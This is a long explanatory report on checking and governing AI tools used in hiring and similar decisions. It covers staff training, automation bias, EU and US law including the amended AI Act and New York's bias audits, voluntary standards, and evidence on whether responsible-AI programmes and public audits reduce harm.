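None of these studies shows whether training has a lasting effect at work. A search found no trial that trained some employees to check AI, left similar employees untrained, and tested both groups weeks later on mistakes in their usual work. The logistics company could run a small trial by splitting its recruiters into two groups at random, as with the vendor's engineers, and training one group first. Some weeks later, before training the second group, it could give everyone the same invented applications with a few bad rankings mixed in, then compare how much of the right and wrong advice each group followed.

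### Feeling confident doesn't mean being good at it

A study of 410 German personnel managers suggests that asking staff whether they feel better prepared after a course, as companies often do, is a poor test of the training. In *Explained, yet misunderstood*, Kalff and Simbeck (2025) had the managers rate their own AI literacy and look at a dashboard that ranked job applicants. The managers then answered "yes", "no" or "you can't tell" to five statements about it, such as whether the person in second place had more suitable skills.

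Managers who rated their AI literacy highly tended to do worse. In the three randomly formed groups, they averaged 2.0 to 2.5 correct answers out of five, while those with low self-ratings averaged 2.7 to 2.9. Kalff and Simbeck suggest overconfidence as an explanation. The study compared people who already differed, so it doesn't show that learning about AI lowers understanding.

Other studies found that confidence was a poor guide to how well people used AI. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports research in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their performance with ChatGPT by more than novices did. In the French school, pupils' opinions of their own abilities didn't reliably predict how well they handled the chatbot. The Estonian students who read the longer text felt they had learned more about using ChatGPT wisely, yet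 they ignored more of its correct answers. A practical test that mixes right and wrong advice would give an employer much better evidence of whether training worked than a satisfaction survey.

### Explanations and richer displays

Instead of training staff to question a score, a company could show them the reasons for it. Kalff and Simbeck tested this by showing each manager a second version of the dashboard with one of three explanations. The managers found the dashboards with explanations more helpful and trustworthy, but usually didn't understand them better. Managers at every level of AI literacy gave fewer correct answers when they saw a summary of the ranking criteria. Explaining what would have to change for an applicant to get a different result confused managers with low AI literacy.

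A list of the most important features did help managers who rated their literacy highly, raising their average from 2.0 to 3.4 correct answers. But this group started with an unusually low score, so some of the improvement may have been a return to normal.

Showing people more about how an AI reached its advice can make the advice more persuasive without helping them judge it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants could also see what the AI had concluded from each source separately. When the two conclusions agreed, these participants followed the overall advice more often than the others did, whether it was right or wrong. Seeing conflicting conclusions made no difference.

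The researchers had arranged the cases so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the sources agreed. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the advice was right, but people treated it as evidence. This result is consistent with the traffic-light trial, because the lights were meant to show which advice was likely to be wrong. A display can help people choose which advice to follow only if it looks different for good and bad advice, and a company has to test whether it does on real cases before adding it to the screen.

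Written explanations also improved people's accuracy in the used-car experiment, but they too made people follow the advice more often, whether or not it was right. When advice is right three times out of four, following it more often can raise the overall score without making anyone better at finding mistakes.

People have some ability to tell good AI advice from bad. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants changed their minds 48% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong. Text explanations were the most misleading for people without AI experience, while bar charts were the most misleading for people with it. An explanation format that works for a software team may therefore not work for recruiters.

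In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found that people continued to rely on a chatbot's answers even when they had fact-checking tools. Some people always checked, while others never did. A friendly chatbot also made people more likely to agree with its wrong answers. The logistics company could avoid depending on individual habits by automatically showing the relevant part of an application beside the score, so that checking a claimed career gap takes no extra clicks.

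### Time to check and authority to disagree

Staff need time to use what they have learned. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends that clinicians make their own assessment before seeing the AI's advice, practise on cases with deliberate AI errors, and pause when the advice conflicts with what they see in the patient. A recruiter with two hours for 200 applications has 36 seconds for each one. If an independent assessment took three minutes, the 200 applications would take ten hours.

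Extra time alone may not improve decisions. The Estonian students who took longer over advice tended to reject more of it, whether it was right or wrong. Students who found the puzzles hard may also have taken longer, so this doesn't show what would happen if everyone had more time. According to Mishra and colleagues, earlier research found that making people think before accepting advice reduces over-reliance but takes more effort. The company could require this only for applicants near the cutoff and a random sample of rejections.

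Recruiters also need to be able to overrule the tool without extra work or a penalty. If they have to justify every disagreement in writing but can agree with one click, agreeing is easier. A manager who praises fast work will also encourage them to agree. The company can require a short reason for both choices and avoid treating frequent disagreement as poor performance.

Managers also don't know about some of the AI use in their organisations. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) cites surveys in which 53% of employees didn't tell their employers that they used generative AI. Managers can't allow time for checking a chatbot's work if they don't know that someone used one. Staff are more likely to tell them if they won't get into trouble for approved uses.

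How a company describes an AI system can also affect how carefully people check its work. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 personnel and finance managers, then asked them to review documents with built-in errors. They randomly told the managers that the documents came from an AI tool, an "AI employee" or a human employee. Across all the managers, the stated source made no statistically clear difference. Fortune (2026) nonetheless reported that treating AI as an employee makes human staff worse at their jobs.

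The label did matter among the 23% of managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on a chart of staff or work roles. They found about 37% of the errors in documents from an "AI employee", compared with 44% in identical documents from an "AI tool", a relative drop of 16%. Even with the better label, they missed more than half of the errors. When the work came from an "AI employee", they were also more likely to ask for someone else to review it, and they assigned less responsibility to themselves and more to the AI. This subgroup contained only about 290 managers, so the result needs repeating.

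### Does human review just shift the blame?

A company can buy a doubtful tool, have a recruiter sign every rejection, and tell applicants that a human made the decision. If the decision is wrong, the recruiter is easy to blame, despite not having chosen the tool, being unable to see its training data, and having had 36 seconds to find the mistake. Human review may then protect the company's reputation more than it protects applicants. It can also make a bad system seem acceptable, because managers assume someone will catch the errors.

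Wiles and colleagues draw on a distinction from economics that helps explain this. Formal authority is the right to approve a decision, and real authority is actual control over it, which depends on information and initiative. A recruiter who approves rankings all day has formal authority, but the tool may determine nearly every outcome. One manager told the researchers that when the AI makes a mistake, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology." Yet a person may still face the consequences, because the company can't discipline software.

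If people review AI output badly, that is a reason to improve the review. Even the managers in the document experiment caught some errors, and without any review every error would reach an applicant. A person can also notice things that the tool has no information about, or listen to an applicant's explanation. Responsibility needn't fall on the reviewer. Wiles and colleagues suggest naming a person who is ultimately responsible for each AI agent's work. In the hiring case, that should be someone with the power to change the tool or the workload, usually a manager.

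This reply is convincing only if the company checks that its reviewers improve decisions. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording a clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, and examining the changes in both directions. Suppose recruiters do this for 200 applications, and experienced warehouse managers later judge which decisions were right. If the tool's advice led recruiters to correct 18 wrong decisions and abandon eight right ones, the net gain was ten right decisions. The records would also show how often recruiters corrected the tool, and whether they did so less often for applicants from one group.

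The company can also add invented applications with known errors in their rankings to recruiters' normal work, as long as it tells staff beforehand. If recruiters catch eight of 20 errors, their true detection rate is probably between 19% and 61%, so the company would need several rounds to get a useful estimate. It should also include some correct but surprising rankings to find out whether recruiters reject good advice.

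If recruiters still miss most of the errors when they have enough time, clear information and the freedom to disagree, the company should stop counting their approval as protection for applicants. It could use the tool only to decide the order in which recruiters read applications, with every application still read, or stop using it for hiring.

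## What does the law require?

European law requires parts of all three practices, although most of these requirements haven't taken effect yet. American rules are narrower and vary from place to place. An organisation can often comply with either without measuring whether its system treats its own applicants or patients fairly.

The main European law is the AI Act of 2024. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, amended it. The Act also covers companies outside the European Union if people use their systems' output within the Union. An American vendor must therefore comply if its tool ranks applicants for jobs at a warehouse in Rotterdam.

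### Which European duties apply now

Most of the duties apply only to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, education or credit scoring. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product that safety law already covers, such as a medical device. A provider can sometimes decide that a system in the first group poses no significant risk, but not if the system profiles people, as a tool that ranks job applicants does.

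| Rule | What it covers | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Support for staff's AI literacy, for any AI system | Applies now |
| Article 4a | Permission to use sensitive data to find and correct bias | Applies now |
| Articles 10, 13, 14 and 26, for listed uses such as hiring | Data quality, instructions, human oversight and deployers' duties | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 27 | Fundamental rights impact assessments by some deployers | 2 December 2027 |
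| Articles 10, 13, 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products | As above | 2 August 2028 |

The high-risk duties for hiring tools were due to start in August 2026, so the amendment delayed them by 16 months.

A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the starting date can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The hiring vendor, for example, could sell its tool to one client in November 2027 and go on selling it to others for years. It's less clear how much the vendor could retrain the tool before the design counted as significantly changed. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.

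### Data: what providers must examine, and when they may use sensitive records

Article 10 of the AI Act makes much of the data review compulsory for providers of high-risk systems. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, has the full wording. Providers must check where the data came from, why any personal data were first collected, and how the data were labelled and cleaned. They must also examine the data for biases that could harm people or lead to illegal discrimination, take steps against those biases, and identify gaps in the data.

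One item on the list, which could catch the fault in the call-centre ratings, is that providers must state their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". If a vendor wrote down "a manager's rating measures how good someone is at the job", someone could at least challenge that assumption.

The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The provider judges these qualities against the system's intended use, including the place and setting where people will use it. Article 10 sets no numerical thresholds, so it doesn't establish whether 500 records of workers over fifty are enough in a dataset of 40,000. Technical standards are supposed to supply such detail.

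To look for bias, a reviewer needs to know who belongs to which group. But European data protection law forbids organisations to use records of ethnicity, health, religion and a few other matters, with narrow exceptions. (Sex and age aren't on this list, so the vendor can compare men and women under the ordinary rules.) Article 4a provides an exception for detecting and correcting bias where using the records is strictly necessary. This exception previously covered only providers of high-risk systems, but it now also covers deployers and the providers of other systems if the bias is likely to affect health or safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The newly covered organisations may use the exception, but they don't have to look for bias.

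The organisation has to meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't do the job.
- The organisation limits re-use of the records and protects them with up-to-date methods, such as replacing names with codes.
- It controls and documents who can see them.
- No other party receives or gets access to them.
- It deletes them once it has corrected the bias or their retention period ends, whichever comes first.
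- It records why it needed them and why other data would not have worked.

Because of the first condition, the logistics company should probably try the résumé tests with invented applicants before it uses real people's ethnicity records. Those tests can't reveal a penalty for foreign work experience, and that limitation would be a reason to use real records.

Other conditions make good testing harder. The company has to delete the records after correcting a bias, but it should repeat the test whenever the model or the applicants change. On a strict reading, the company also can't send the records to an outside auditor, so its own staff would have to run the test.

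In *The AI Omnibus* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi and eight other organisations warn that the wider exception could make sensitive data a normal part of AI development. They also doubt that replacing names with codes protects people, because AI tools are getting better at working out who they are. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the EU's two data protection bodies, the EDPB and the EDPS, supported the extension in principle because uncorrected bias can also harm people. But they objected that the original proposal had lowered the standard from "strictly necessary" to "necessary", and the final law restored the stricter wording. The extension seems justified on balance, because deployers can't properly test for ethnic bias without sensitive data.

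### Context: what deployers must do

Buyers will get better documents once Article 13 applies. The provider's instructions must state the system's intended use, its tested accuracy, and any known circumstances that could lower that accuracy or put people at risk. They must also state how well the system performs for particular groups, but only "when appropriate", which gives the provider some room to omit poor results.

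Article 26 requires the deployer to use the system according to those instructions. If the deployer controls the input data, it must ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and applicants have a right to know that such a system is being used to help make decisions about them.

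Article 26 does not require the logistics company to test the tool on its own past applicants before using it. The company could comply by following the instructions and watching for obvious problems, without learning that the tool rejects qualified women more often than qualified men.

A deployer can also become a provider, with all of a provider's duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A company that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants would probably meet the last condition. It would then have to comply with Article 10, although it can't see the chatbot's training data. The original supplier normally has to help by providing documents, information about known faults and access for testing. But it doesn't have to if it has clearly stated that customers must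 not turn its system into a high-risk one, so the company should read the supplier's terms before it starts.

A context check begins with a written description of a decision, and Article 27 comes closest to requiring one. Certain deployers must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using a high-risk system. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it could affect, the specific risks to those groups, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They must send the results to the authorities and update the assessment when circumstances change.

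The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It doesn't cover an ordinary private employer with a hiring tool, so the logistics company wouldn't have to comply with it.

The amendment allows deployers to reuse parts of the data protection assessment that they may already have to write. EDRi accepts that this can avoid duplication but fears that some deployers will copy the older document without adding to it. In practice, data protection assessments tend to focus on data security, but a tool that keeps data secure can still rank people unfairly. The EU's AI Office has to develop a questionnaire, which could reduce this risk if it covers each item in Article 27 separately. A deployer can still complete a full assessment without measuring anything, because the assessment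 is a description of risks.

### People: literacy and oversight

Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since July 2026 they have had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The measures must still take account of what staff already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect, so showing engineers and recruiters the same video would probably not meet this requirement.

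Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Awareness is a modest goal, since people who know that AI makes mistakes still accept many of them. The requirement for authority and support is more promising. A recruiter who has 36 seconds for each application and a manager who discourages disagreement does not really have the "necessary support", and a regulator could say so under this Act, though not until December 2027.

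### Was Europe right to soften the rules?

The European Parliament and Council justify the delay mainly by pointing out that the technical standards and national authorities were late. Companies would have had to comply with the law's general wording without the promised guidance, at a higher cost. They also argue that a strict AI literacy duty doesn't suit every kind of organisation and burdens small firms in particular. They add that literacy should be a priority whatever the law requires. This is a weak argument for relaxing the duty, because the companies that most need it are those that don't see literacy as a priority.

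The first proposal went further than the final law by moving the literacy duty from companies to governments and the European Commission, which would only have encouraged companies to act. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected to literacy becoming "a mere recommendation". The EDPB and EDPS suggested publishing guidance on how to comply instead of removing the duty. The final text partly meets these objections by keeping a duty on companies and requiring the Commission to publish practical examples.

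EDRi makes a similar case against the delay, saying that better guidance and properly funded authorities would have solved the problem. It also points out that the exemption for existing products rewards providers for selling systems before the deadline.

Some critics who think the law was too demanding also dislike the delay. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the main faults lie in the Act's design. The same standards are meant to cover health care, policing and education, and a provider that had no standard to follow in 2026 may still have none at the new deadline. Raposo adds that complicated rules favour companies with plenty of lawyers. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, which investigates maladministration in EU bodies, also called for more openness about how the standards are being written (*Commission asked to enhance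 transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The delay probably matters more than the weaker literacy duty. There is little evidence that general courses help staff catch errors, so people lose little protection if companies run slightly fewer of them. The delayed duties, which cover data quality, test results by group and reviewers with real authority, are more likely to help. Companies must still obey European discrimination law in the meantime, but an applicant can't easily use that law without knowing that a tool ranked them 180th.

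### New York City's compulsory bias audits

New York City has one of the few laws that require a measurement of bias. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers tools that substantially help employers decide whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year. The employer has to publish a summary of the results and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

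The auditor calculates selection-rate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which can miss a gap in who gets interviewed. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the logistics company, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The ratio is 48 / 52 = 0.92, which looks fine. But if recruiters interview only the top 40, made up of 30 men and 10 women, the ratio of interview rates is 10 / 30 = 0.33.

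The audit also measures bias only in outcomes, not in errors, and it doesn't have to cover age or disability. An employer that has never used the tool can rely on an audit based on other employers' applicants, but such an audit is a poor substitute for local validation. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although the figure might help someone suing for discrimination.

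Few employers have published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, because some don't use automated hiring tools and the rest can decide for themselves that a tool doesn't contribute enough to hiring decisions to be covered. An employer that says a recruiter always makes the final decision may conclude that it has nothing to audit. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an employer that has published nothing is breaking the law, and the paper's title refers to this problem.

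The New York State Comptroller, a separate office from the city comptroller who examined the MyCity project, audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. So few complaints are weak evidence of compliance, because applicants seldom know that a tool scored them, and those who never get the notice are the least likely to find out.

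New York's experience suggests that a law requiring bias measurement needs to define clearly who must do it, and needs an authority that actively looks for breaches. A public register of tools would help with both, because an inspector could check whether each listed tool had an audit.

### Colorado and the federal government

In 2024 Colorado passed a much broader law. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. Deployers would have to assess a system's impact, tell people about its use, and let them correct wrong data and appeal. In 2025 lawmakers postponed the start from February to June 2026 so they had time to rewrite the law. A company with applicants in Colorado should check the state's current text and dates rather than rely on summaries of the 2024 version.

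Federal agencies have their own rules. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies operate, issued memorandum M-25-21. It defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to put minimum practices in place for such systems. They have to test a system for its expected real-world use before deploying it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, arrange human oversight and offer people an appeal. An agency must stop using a system that doesn't meet these requirements, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

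On paper, this is closer to a proper check of whether an AI system suits its setting than anything in Article 26 of the EU AI Act. However, it binds only federal agencies, and waivers are decided by an official at the same agency that wants to use the system.

### Can the vendor be liable?

Private American employers are mainly subject to ordinary discrimination law, under which applicants usually sue the employer. *Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in California, tests whether applicants can also sue the company that supplies the hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and that employers turned him down every time.

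In July 2024 the judge rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, but allowed Mobley to argue that it acted as the employers' agent. An agent is someone an employer has given part of its own job to do. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools recommended some applicants and rejected others, work that employers traditionally do themselves. A supplier whose software only stored applications or sorted them by an employer's fixed rules would have a stronger defence against this argument.

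In May 2025 the judge let the age discrimination claim go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over, who could choose to join. Neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminated, and neither binds other courts or releases the employers from liability. But the risk of a very large claim gives vendors a reason to examine their labels and test results before a customer asks. It also gives the logistics company a reason to settle in its contract who will keep the records, pay for testing and share the results for each group.

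### What the voluntary standards ask for

A company can organise this work using the AI Risk Management Framework, a free, voluntary standard that NIST released in January 2023. It sorts the work into four functions.

| Function | What the company does | In the hiring case |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, assigns responsibility and trains staff | Names a manager who can stop the tool |
| Map | Describes the setting, the intended use and the people affected | Records that the tool will rank warehouse supervisors |
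| Measure | Tests the system, including for bias, in conditions like those of real use | Compares error rates for men and women on past applications |
| Manage | Decides which risks to deal with, acts on them and keeps watching | Changes the label, limits the tool's use or withdraws it |

The framework covers all three practices, but it sets no thresholds and nobody checks whether a company has followed it. A company that tested its tool on 5,000 applicants and one that only held a meeting could both say they use the framework.

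ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, describes a management system for AI, which means the policies, roles and routines by which a company controls its AI work. A company that follows the standard must assess risks and effects on people, make sure that staff are competent, audit itself, and correct what goes wrong. The standard's controls also cover the quality and origin of data. An independent body can certify that the company meets the standard.

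The certificate covers this management process, not the results of any system. The certifier would check that the hiring vendor has a procedure for reviewing data, follows it and keeps records. It wouldn't retrain the model with a better label or count how many qualified women the tool rejects. A vendor could check 40,000 ratings for missing values and typing errors every year and pass every audit without ever asking whether the managers were fair.

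The certificate also doesn't establish compliance with the EU's AI Act, and it may cover only part of the vendor's business. A buyer should first check whether the scope printed on it includes the hiring tool. If it does, the buyer has some evidence that the vendor will notice and deal with complaints, but still needs the test results by group and a test on its own applicants.

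## Do company-wide programmes reduce harm?

Many companies now combine data review, context checks and training in a single programme, usually called "responsible AI". A typical programme has a written policy, specialist staff and a committee that reviews new systems. Even a certified process helps applicants only if it changes how the company treats them. Companies' use of these programmes is well documented, but evidence that fewer people come to harm because of them is very hard to find.

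### What companies do

The 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed suggest that companies have changed how they handle fairness since 2019. In the earlier studies, many developers did not see fairness as part of their job, and those who found a bias often did so by chance or heard about it from outsiders. Studies since 2023 describe specialist roles, routine fairness tests, wider use of toolkits and internal records of the failures that users report. Some companies now count good documentation towards performance targets. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they also saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important.

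But more than 120 of the studies report that practitioners lack expertise or training, even when this work is their job. More than 120 also report that companies rank the work below other AI development, so at least 80 report both.

The low ranking can undo much of the progress. A fairness specialist at the hiring vendor would probably have to work within the product team's timetable and budget. If a proper test takes three weeks and the launch is in four days, she will run a superficial one, and a manager who has promised customers a date will resist any delay. Deng and colleagues describe severely understaffed teams and specialists who burn out. Start-ups find it even harder to find resources for this work.

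Practitioners told researchers that four arguments can persuade managers: new tools reduce the effort, good practice protects profits and reputation, customers ask for it, and the law requires it or soon will. The profit argument is weak in hiring, because a wrongful rejection seldom costs the company money if the applicant never learns of it. Customer demand is more promising. If the logistics company refuses to buy without test results for each group, the vendor's specialist can give the sales team a reason for the delay that they will understand.

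These studies are weak evidence about companies in general. Of the 161 papers, 106 used interviews and only two included experiments, and people who work on fairness have an obvious reason to say they need more staff. Most participants came from the United States and Europe, and only nine papers included anyone from Asia. The review gives the share of papers with American participants as about 80% in one passage and 38% in another. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft, which sells AI, and all nine had published papers of the kind they were reviewing. Their conclusions are unflattering to industry, which makes bias in the companies' favour less of a concern. The bigger limitation is that the number of papers that mention a problem doesn't measure how many companies have it or how many people it hurts.

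### Why harm is hard to count

An incident enters the statistics only if someone notices it and reports it:

recorded incidents = number of uses × harm rate × share noticed × share of those reported

Suppose two employers each use a tool to screen 10,000 applicants. The first has a good programme. It wrongly rejects 50 qualified people, and notices and reports 20 of these mistakes. The second has no programme. It wrongly rejects 200 qualified people, notices ten of these mistakes and reports five. The first employer harms a quarter as many people but reports four times as many incidents, so anyone who judged the two by their reports would wrongly conclude that the second did less harm.

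The number of uses is usually unknown too, so incident counts alone can't show whether the recorded risk per use has changed. If recorded incidents rise by half while use doubles, that risk falls by a quarter.

Companies that adopt programmes also differ from those that don't, which can distort comparisons between them. A large bank may have careful lawyers and well-kept data whether or not it has an AI policy, so its systems could be safer from the start. Including such companies makes programmes look more effective than they are. Another company may adopt a programme just after a scandal, when its systems are worse than most, and this makes programmes look less effective. There is no good estimate of which effect is larger.

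### What incident databases can show

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review from Stanford University's HAI institute, counts 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Human editors check each submission, which makes the records fairly reliable but skews them towards prominent cases and English-language news. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects news reports in many languages. It found 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), incidents are hard to compare because definitions, monitoring and reporting are inconsistent. Neither database is likely to include the case of the strong applicant whom the tool ranked 180th, because no journalist would hear about it.

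Incident records are more useful for showing what happens after harm becomes public. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify the responses to 1,060 incidents from a third public collection. Those responsible made some kind of statement in 51% of cases. Only 28% of cases led to any reform and 15% to any remedy, such as compensation, and the company withdrew the product or feature in 4%. News reports will have missed some quiet fixes, and the smallest percentages are uncertain because the model's labels matched those of human coders for only 87% of the actions in a check. Even so, public statements seem to be much more common than reforms or remedies.

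*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) comes closer to this question. It uses data on 1,123 incidents to examine whether internal monitoring is associated with better compliance. Such data can show how organisations behave after something has gone wrong, but not whether monitoring prevents incidents, because organisations that avoided incidents aren't included.

### What surveys can show, and who runs them

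A survey can include companies that had no incidents, but the answers depend heavily on the question. *Responsible enterprise AI in the agentic era* (Infosys Knowledge Institute, 2025), from the research arm of a large IT services company, surveyed about 1,500 senior executives at companies with revenue above $1 billion, and 95% said that AI had caused at least one problem at their company in the past two years. In a 2025 survey by Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey, only 8% of organisations reported an AI incident. Infosys counted inaccurate predictions and a "lack of explainability" as problems, whereas the Stanford HAI and McKinsey survey appears to have counted only incidents that caused actual harm.

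Infosys also scored each company against its own standard for responsible AI. The 25 companies that met the standard in full, which it calls leaders, lost an average of $10,700 per AI project to incidents, 39% less than the $17,600 lost by the companies below them. This is thin evidence, partly because there are so few leaders. The cost comparison used only 1,029 of the 1,502 responses, so it may include fewer than 25 of them. Companies also get credit under the standard for reducing the environmental impact of AI, which has nothing to do with bias. The figures cover only direct financial losses to the company, so they might not include any of the harm from a tool that rejected hundreds of qualified women.

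However, companies with more than 25 people working on responsible AI had 16% higher losses than those with smaller teams. The Infosys Knowledge Institute suggests that large teams oversee more projects and detect more incidents. That may well be true, but the leaders' lower losses could then also reflect fewer risky projects or poorer detection. Treating low losses as success and high losses as good detection would mean that no result could count against the programmes. Infosys sells responsible-AI services and has a commercial interest in a favourable interpretation, although it did publish this unfavourable result and acknowledges that its correlations have several possible explanations.

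The same survey helps explain why managers give this work a low priority. Companies spent about 25% of their AI budgets on responsible AI, while direct losses from incidents came to about 8%. To a finance director who sees only these figures, prevention appears to cost about three times as much as the failures. But the losses might have been far larger without the spending, and the accounts don't include harm to applicants.

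In the survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, the share of businesses with no responsible-AI policy fell from 24% to 11% between 2024 and 2025, but the share that reported an incident stayed at 8%. Among those that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. According to AI News, the share of organisations that rated their response to incidents as "excellent" also fell, from 28% to 18%. These figures don't show that policies fail, because companies were probably using more AI in 2025, and an organisation that starts looking for faults may find more and rate its own response lower. McKinsey also advises companies on AI, so neither survey comes from a wholly disinterested source.

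*Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) cites a survey in which 68% of organisations that had suffered a security breach had no AI governance policy. That figure alone doesn't show whether a policy helps, because it needs to be compared with the percentage for organisations that had no breach. If that were also 68%, the survey would show no link between having a policy and avoiding a breach.

### When auditors name the companies

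An outside test with published results gives better evidence that companies repair biased products. In May 2017, for a study called Gender Shades, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for guessing whether a face is a man's or a woman's. They used photographs of members of parliament, which were more evenly balanced between men and women, and between lighter and darker skin, than the usual test collections by a wide margin. The researchers sent the companies the results privately in December 2017 and named the companies publicly in February 2018.

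Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each product's highest and lowest error rates across groups. In 2018 the highest rate was always for darker-skinned women and the lowest for lighter-skinned men.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
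| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 |

All three named companies had released new versions within about seven months, and overall accuracy also improved in these versions. The researchers had not given the companies the test photographs, so they couldn't train on them. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites the follow-up as evidence that public tests with separate results for each group can prompt meaningful changes.

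The audit probably deserves credit for the named companies' improvement, but the comparison lacks 2017 results for Amazon and Kairos, the two companies the audit did not name. Without those results, we can't tell how much the two had improved on their own. The named companies might have been about to release better products anyway. The main reason to credit the audit is that Amazon's and Kairos's gaps in 2018 were similar to those of the named companies before the audit.

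The follow-up also shows why a buyer shouldn't rely on a supplier's own figures. IBM tested its new version on a copy of the audit and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, whereas Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0%. IBM had counted only the answers that its software gave with more than 99% confidence. A buyer whose system acts on every answer would see an error rate closer to 17.0%.

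Later audits found that the improvement was real but narrow. In *Saving Face* (2020), Microsoft's software identified gender correctly in 99.94% of cases, and Amazon's, which had also been publicly audited by then, did well. Clarifai's, which no public audit had tested on this task, had noticeably larger gaps between groups. All three companies' software did worst at guessing age, which the earlier audits hadn't measured. *Two-Face* (2021) used other photographs, some of them digitally altered, and found that Microsoft's software was the most accurate overall but was least accurate on Black women. In *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (2024), the gap in accuracy between men and women on faces from the Global South reached 10% for Microsoft and 38.5% for Face++.

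The photographs were different, so Face++ hadn't necessarily got worse. More likely, its repair worked for people who resembled those in the first audit but less well for others. The hiring vendor could make the same mistake if it fixed its scores for women over fifty after a complaint but never checked those for applicants who had worked abroad.

Repairs can also cause harm. After the first audit, IBM built a more diverse collection of faces from photographs that people had posted on Flickr, and those people had never agreed to this use. The audits measured errors in products rather than harm to people, so they don't show that anyone was treated better. They also don't show whether the companies' internal programmes deserve any credit, because outside pressure and internal reform happened at the same time. Microsoft set up an ethics committee and IBM published a set of principles in the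 months after the audit.

### Paperwork or the capacity to fix things?

Sceptics think programmes mainly produce documents, and their best argument comes from history. Deng and colleagues cite research by Lauren Edelman on how American employers responded to laws against discrimination. The laws were vague about what employers had to do, so employers set up personnel departments and procedures. Courts came to treat these as signs of good faith, even when employers' practices stayed the same. Ari Waldman later described a similar pattern in privacy.

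The hiring vendor's team could fill in a datasheet, run a fairness toolkit, and present both to a committee that approves the tool without questioning the managers' ratings. The vendor could point to this record if an applicant sued. The programme would then make things slightly worse, because customers who would have been suspicious of an unchecked tool would trust this one. Practitioners in several of the reviewed studies fear that their own work is becoming a "check-the-box" exercise.

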